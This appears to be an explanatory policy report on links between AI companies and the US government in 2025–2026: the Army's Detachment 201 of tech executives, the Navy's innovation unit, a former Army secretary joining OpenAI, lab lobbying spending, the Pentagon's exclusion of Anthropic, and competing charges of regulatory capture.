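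On 1 July 2025, the group Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. Its letter, which MeriTalk reported, compared them to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox" and warned that members could use their positions or non-public government information to benefit their employers. It did not identify any member who had done so.

### The contracts of June 2025

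The timing of the first swearing-in was awkward because Meta, OpenAI and Palantir were all winning or seeking defence contracts. The month before, Meta had announced a venture with Anduril, which makes drones and other military technology, to pursue defence contracts for augmented-reality equipment. The two companies were competing together to supply the Army's next headset for soldiers. Within days of the ceremony, OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract to develop AI tools. Palantir had won an Army contract worth more than $750 million in May.

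The Army responded that members take no part in procurement. "They're not making acquisition decisions," its spokesman Steve Warren told reporters that June, and in 2026 Howard said members were "legally barred from the vendor selection process".

The timing alone does not prove that the executives' Army posts led to the deals. Palantir's contract and Meta's venture came before their executives joined the Army, and Meta's venture was a deal between two companies that no Army officer had to approve. OpenAI's contract followed too quickly for a few days of part-time service to explain it. Anthropic, Google and xAI won Pentagon awards of the same size that summer with no one in the unit. The simplest explanation for the timing is that the Pentagon wanted more commercial AI and was pursuing both the products and the people who made them.

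But the dates do not rule out a benefit to members' employers, because any benefit would probably come later. Better evidence would be a record of a member promoting his company's product to a general, or an Army requirement written so that only that company could meet it. Comparing contract awards to companies with and without members would help less, because seven people are too few and their employers were already large or well connected.

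Rival companies may lose confidence in the process even if nothing improper happens. Several officials told Military.com that perceptions of favouritism could taint future deals with the members' companies. Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired Army lawyer and former deputy general counsel for the Army's inspector general, told Mayes-Osterman that the conflicts of interest were "blatant" and that she would have questions if she were a competitor.

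A ban on choosing vendors also does not cover the earlier stage, when the Army decides what kind of product to buy. The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* reported that members would advise the service on "acquiring more commercial technology". An officer who persuades generals to rely on commercial AI enlarges his employer's market, even if he never sees a bid. Section 208 rarely covers such broad advice, which was also the problem with Eric Schmidt's work for the Pentagon.

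### What the members do, and why they wear uniforms

At first the Army presented the four as technology experts. Warren said they had a "sixth sense" and would help it think about its use of AI. By July 2025 Sankar was telling Mayes-Osterman that his work would have little to do directly with technology or AI. He would advise on recruitment and talent, which he called "a safe space for me". The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, later confirmed to DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist.

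The unit's basic difficulty is that executives know most about the fields in which their companies do business, so the more strictly the lawyers apply conflict-of-interest rules, the less the Army can use the expertise it recruited. If Sankar really does only personnel work, the conflict is small, but a human-resources executive could have done that job.

The Army reports that the unit, in its first year, influenced the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's arsenals and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. Miller added that members had helped place software developers in combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division and adapt ideas from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. Neither account specifies which member did what, or what the Army would have done without them. Kelsey Baker wrote in *Big Tech executives are joining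 a special Army unit* (2026) that members' daily duties were still unclear. Howard told her that they brainstormed with senior leaders and advised teams directly on "technical system changes". Advising on such changes sounds closer to the companies' business than recruitment does.

This work resembles consulting, which the Pentagon could already get without new officers. It had a category of outside adviser called "highly qualified experts", and its Defense Digital Service brought in technology workers full time for up to two years. Parmeter said the department wanted to go beyond such arrangements. Warren said the point was partly "getting them on the inside" and making them feel invested. Weil argued soldiers would take advice more seriously from someone who wore the same uniform and had taken the same oath.

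Miller made a similar case in January 2026, saying that units respond differently to a person in uniform and that the executives were willing to get shot at "because they are deployable assets". The Army had told WIRED in 2025 that it would not send the executives into battle.

Officials also pointed to earlier commissions for executives. The Army made William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, a lieutenant general in 1942, and had commissioned a railway executive in 1917. These are weak precedents for Detachment 201, because both men served full time in a world war. In Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025), Colonel Dave Butler, a spokesman for George, acknowledged that the Army used to do this in wartime and said it was now doing it beforehand to prepare and deter.

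Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officers, officials, analysts and congressional aides and found strong support for bringing technical talent into uniform, though nearly all of them criticised how the Army had launched the unit. Katherine Kuzminski, a personnel expert at the Center for a New American Security, said that a war in the Indo-Pacific would require more people like this, and suggested also recruiting logistics experts from UPS and FedEx. Richard Fontaine, the Anthropic trustee, heads her think tank. Logistics companies also sell to the military, so her suggestion would bring in a wider range of skills without removing the conflict of interest.

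Shannon French, an ethicist who taught at the Naval Academy for 11 years, doubted that the military's needs were the main reason for the appointments. She told Mayes-Osterman that "tremendous AI hype" from the members' own companies was a bigger factor. Her criticism is close to a charge of cultural capture. Recusal would not prevent this, because an officer who avoids every decision about his employer can still spread his industry's view of what wars will require.

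Army service could also influence the executives' decisions at their companies. Steven Levy, who wrote the WIRED article, asked whom the officers would be serving when their companies decided how the military could use their AI. OpenAI still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons, while the Army had told its new officers to help make the force more lethal. Weil answered that his service was a personal matter and that many military uses of AI do not involve killing. Parmeter thought a wider perspective would improve the executives' decisions at their companies. Neither answer rules out divided loyalty, though there is no public evidence that any member changed a company's policy on the Army's behalf.

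### The Navy's version

The Navy announced a similar unit in June 2026. *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Navy Innovation Unit will combine 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with 10 recruits straight from the private sector. The recruits are founders and chief executives who enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, the latter equivalent to an Army lieutenant colonel. The Navy advertised the 10 places on social media and received about 300 applications, avoiding the closed recruitment that had embarrassed the Army.

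Pairing newcomers with experienced reservists may also help, since the reservists know how the Navy works and have already worked under its ethics rules. But a founder usually owns a much larger share of a company than a hired executive does, and a small company's value can depend on one military contract. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy for manpower, said the recruits would get a chance to "go run wild within our systems". For him, the programme's purpose is to bring in people who "go in and out of government" while keeping their base in the private sector.

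### Civilian appointees

Executives who took civilian posts in the second Trump administration have far more power than a part-time lieutenant colonel. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, co-founded Cerberus Capital Management, a private equity firm with investments in defence companies. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been a senior executive at Uber and had invested in start-ups. Michael Obadal worked at Anduril when the administration nominated him for the Army's second-ranking civilian post. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and sells to the Pentagon.

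None of the four came directly from a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Kratsios's old company was the closest, since the labs were among its customers. Unlike the members of Detachment 201, the four took full-time government jobs, so their conflicts of interest come mainly from investments they still hold, loyalty to former colleagues, and the prospect of returning to industry. The law deals with the investments better than with the other two.

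### The Army secretary joins OpenAI

Dan Driscoll was secretary of the Army when it formed Detachment 201, and he swore in the detachment's second group in June 2026. He left the Pentagon that September after 18 months in office, following widely reported disagreements with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation. He joined OpenAI two months later.

His title is senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. OpenAI said he would advise its leaders and outside partners on using AI to strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with a particular focus on American allies. He will also help the company's teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions.

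Federal law allows him to take the job but limits what he can do in it. He is barred for life from representing OpenAI over contracts he handled as secretary, and the 2017 ban on lobbying activities should keep him from lobbying the Defense Department, even behind the scenes, until about September 2028. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a briefing he gave OpenAI's staff was general advice or preparation for a sales meeting. In 2026 the Pentagon requested changes to the ban that would permit both.

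Work with allies raises fewer legal difficulties because these rules restrict approaches to the US government. A former Army secretary is generally allowed to promote an American company's products to a foreign defence ministry. Driscoll would be well placed to do so because he has travelled around Europe for talks on ending the war in Ukraine.

His record in office also suited companies like OpenAI. He pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems and to cut red tape for drone makers, according to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). In May 2025 he said on a podcast that he would consider it a success if one of the big traditional contractors went out of business within two years. It is more likely that OpenAI hired him because he believed in commercial technology than that he took these positions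 to please a future employer. He was stating them openly some 18 months before OpenAI hired him, and his policies helped hundreds of companies, most of which had no job to offer him.

Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that the appointment continued OpenAI's practice of hiring important officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. If OpenAI hired Driscoll partly for his access, that access was limited. He had reportedly fallen out with Hegseth, the defence secretary, and George, his closest military counterpart in promoting start-ups, had been ousted in April. But Driscoll still knows many of the officers and civilians who run the Army's programmes, and they may stay in their jobs longer than Hegseth.

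Driscoll did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. In a statement released with the appointment, he said he was joining OpenAI to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly, "for the people who keep us safe".

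## Lobbying, the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the charge of capture, 2026

Dan Driscoll is not allowed to lobby the Pentagon for OpenAI until about September 2028, but the company already employs people who are. Companies must report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter, so outsiders can track lobbying more easily than the effect of a hire.

### What the labs spend in Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and both spent at a faster rate in 2026. The Anthropic figures below come from filings collected by Legilist, Anthropic's official first-quarter report (2026), and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The OpenAI figures come from DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the Revolving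 Door Project and Issue One.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | nearly $3 million | $3.13 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

OpenAI's 2025 total is the least certain, because the company and its nonprofit filed separate reports. In the second quarter, the company reported $620,000 and the nonprofit $150,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025).

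The Revolving Door Project gives the same totals for the first half of 2026, $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic. It also says OpenAI paid outside lobbying firms $660,000 and Anthropic paid them $1.54 million. Adding these fees to the totals would probably count them twice, since a company that lobbies for itself is supposed to report all its lobbying expenses, including payments to outside firms.

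Some published totals seem to add them anyway. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million, so the growth figure is more reliable than the total.

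The labs still spend little on lobbying by the standards of the technology industry. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Most of the labs' lobbying has little to do with the armed forces. OpenAI's topics in early 2026 included copyright and cloud computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

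The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60%. The magazine called these sums modest beside those of the five largest arms makers, which it put in the "hundreds of millions" without saying over what period.

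The AI industry spends much more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers, their executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that keep their donors secret. Quartz (2026) put the industry's commitments through super PACs at $265 million or more by July.

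OpenAI executives helped found and fund Leading the Future, which supports candidates friendly to the industry, while Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Groups tied to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator, in a Democratic primary in New York, but he lost to a rival who benefited from Leading the Future's attacks on Bores, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*.

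### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in early 2026, even though it had money, lobbyists and an advisory council that included a former acting defence secretary. The dispute is a useful test of how much connections help a company.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would leave the law as the only limit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeal court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, and that Anthropic refused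 on 26 February.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Contractors may not use them in work for the Pentagon either.

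The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, and got opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

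On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

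On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stays in force until it does. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), published that day, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

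Anthropic's competitors took the work. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI had signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said the military would not use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

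If OpenAI's contract contains those limits, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding. But OpenAI may instead have accepted the "any lawful use" wording and relied on existing law, or on its own technical safeguards, to prevent the same uses. The companies and the Pentagon have published little about the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI conceded, which makes it hard to judge whether connections influenced the Pentagon's treatment of the two labs.

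### What Anthropic's connections bought

Connections may count for very little. Anthropic's well-connected advisers did not prevent the company's break with the Pentagon, and OpenAI did not need special connections to get its agreement, since several other companies signed one too.

But this was a hard test, because Hegseth had staked his authority on a public deadline. A former official's phone call is most likely to help when the recipient has no strong view, for instance about which of two similar products to try first. Connections that failed to persuade Hegseth could still have helped Anthropic win its earlier Pentagon contract, or could help another lab with a decision that nobody outside a programme office notices.

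The company's lobbying reports also show outsiders little of such an effort. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" among its topics and said its lobbyists had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter added the Commerce and Treasury departments. Neither report lists the Defense Department. The law requires companies to disclose only which agencies their registered lobbyists contacted, so a chief executive's meeting with the defence secretary need not appear. Outside firms file their own reports, and advisers who never contact the government on the company's behalf file nothing.

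Alternatively, Anthropic may have had connections to the wrong party. Three of the lobbyists in its first-quarter report were new, and two had worked in the Biden administration until January 2025, one as a special assistant at the Defense Department and the other as the president's liaison to the Senate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, had already accused the company of hiring staff to advance Biden's AI agenda, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

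A comparison with OpenAI weakens this explanation. OpenAI had hired more senior Biden officials than Anthropic and still got a classified agreement. Anthropic's council included Republicans, one of whom, Patrick Shanahan, had run the Pentagon for Trump. Anthropic also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump, and in May it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, as the Revolving Door Project reported, but neither step ended the dispute.

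Former staff may be the wrong connections to count. Reflection AI, a fairly new firm, was one of the companies that signed a classified agreement. Its investors include 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner and led the investment. There is no public evidence that he helped the firm get the agreement. But a family or donor tie of this kind puts a company closer to this administration's decision-makers than a former deputy from the last administration can.

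The timing best fits the explanation that the state disciplines the labs more than they capture it. The Pentagon changed its terms, set a deadline, excluded the one company that refused, and signed up its competitors within months. Other suppliers could infer that they too risked exclusion if they refused. Anthropic makes this argument in its petition, warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has a legal interest in making that argument, but the sequence of events supports it.

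This explanation also has limits. Anthropic did not give in, and one court ruled for it. The Pentagon depends on a handful of companies for the most capable models, so each exclusion leaves it with less choice. And if OpenAI did obtain similar limits on paper, discipline can't fully explain the break. The Pentagon would have been reacting to how much it trusted each company, which personal relationships and party loyalty could have affected.

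The Pentagon's power over a supplier does not rule out capture elsewhere in the government. The Pentagon can punish a lab that refuses its terms while the White House writes weak safety rules for every lab.

### The charge that labs buy contracts and weak rules

The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies hire former officials to get "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts". Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that industry had become influential in national security policy and that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability".

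The best evidence about rules concerns the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which calls for developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Sacks, who has a financial interest in the industry as an investor in defence technology, adjusted and approved the order, and that the final version was weaker than what the White House had floated earlier.

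On contracts, the Pentagon adopted much of what the industry had asked for. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar of Palantir published an essay calling for faster buying and less regulation. The next year Hegseth made flexible "other transaction" agreements a preferred way to buy software and abolished the department's slow process for setting detailed requirements for new equipment. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 members to its Defense Policy Board, including Theo Wold of Palantir and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had publicly promoted "other transaction" agreements.

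One objection to the charge of capture is that these officials already agreed with the companies. President Bill Clinton signed a law in the 1990s that required the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld attacked the department's purchasing bureaucracy in 2001. The government had already scrapped Biden's order on AI safety, so it had little need for OpenAI to persuade it that rules should be voluntary. The industry also does not always get what it wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies had supported the ban.

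This reply is more convincing for contracts than for the executive order. Both parties have wanted faster military purchasing for decades, so the industry's influence on contracts is hard to separate from long-standing policy. According to the public account, the order had a stronger version and then a weaker one, and Sacks, an investor, worked on the text in between. The drafts, which would show whether he or someone else removed the stronger provisions, are not public.

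### The charge that Anthropic wants rules to shut out rivals

Sacks made the opposite charge in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The charge rests on an old economic argument that safety laws give large companies an advantage, because they can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and paperwork over far more revenue than small ones can. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

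Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. It has put $40 million into electing people who favour regulation, and its lobbyists work on export controls and distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Restrictions on chip exports and distillation would hold back Chinese developers, which often give their models away and so undercut Anthropic's prices. Anthropic presents such measures as protection for national security, and they could serve both that purpose and its commercial interests.

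Amodei replied to Sacks that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer on start-ups, because the threshold puts the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but a weaker one on mid-sized companies, which may have to take on those duties just as they begin to threaten the leaders. Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends on its thresholds and costs, so critics would have to show that a particular bill does so, and Sacks's post did not.

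The Pentagon dispute doesn't settle this charge. Anthropic lost a lot by keeping its two limits, which suggests that it means at least some of what it says about dangerous uses of AI. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules that restrict it. And an attempt at capture may fail, as this one largely had at the federal level while Sacks was in the White House.

### What policy experts told researchers

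Few researchers have studied capture in AI policy directly. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked the experts which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The first two match the Revolving Door Project's charge. The third is closer to what critics say about Anthropic, though it concerns the content of the rules more than their effect on competitors.

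Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten said that companies influenced academic research, and nine said that companies controlled the information reaching policymakers. Seven named the media, and the same number named cultural capture through status. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers.

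That ranking is only limited evidence against treating hiring as the main route of influence. The sample was small, and the study relied on experts' opinions without tracing any decision to one of the six channels. It also came out before Detachment 201, most of the hires since 2024 and the Pentagon dispute, and it covered regulation rather than military purchasing.

Its recommendations included more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements. Bringing more technical experts into government could increase movement through the revolving door, since many of them work at the labs.

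### Rules for a future regulator's staff

Some bills before Congress in late 2026 would create a federal AI regulator, which would face the same problem. Unless the final law adds its own limits, the regulator's staff would be subject to the general executive-branch rules. Sections 207 and 208 would limit their later contacts with the government and their conflicts of interest, but would not stop them from taking a job at a company they had overseen. The stricter lobbying ban of 2017 would not apply, because it covers only former defence officials.

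An evaluator could therefore test a lab's model in the spring and work for that lab in the summer, as long as someone else dealt with the regulator. In banking, Congress has barred senior examiners who recently oversaw a bank from taking a paid job there for a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI would keep evaluators from joining the companies they had just tested but let them work elsewhere. However, there are so few leading labs that an evaluator might have tested all of them within a year, and the rule would then exclude that person from most of the field.
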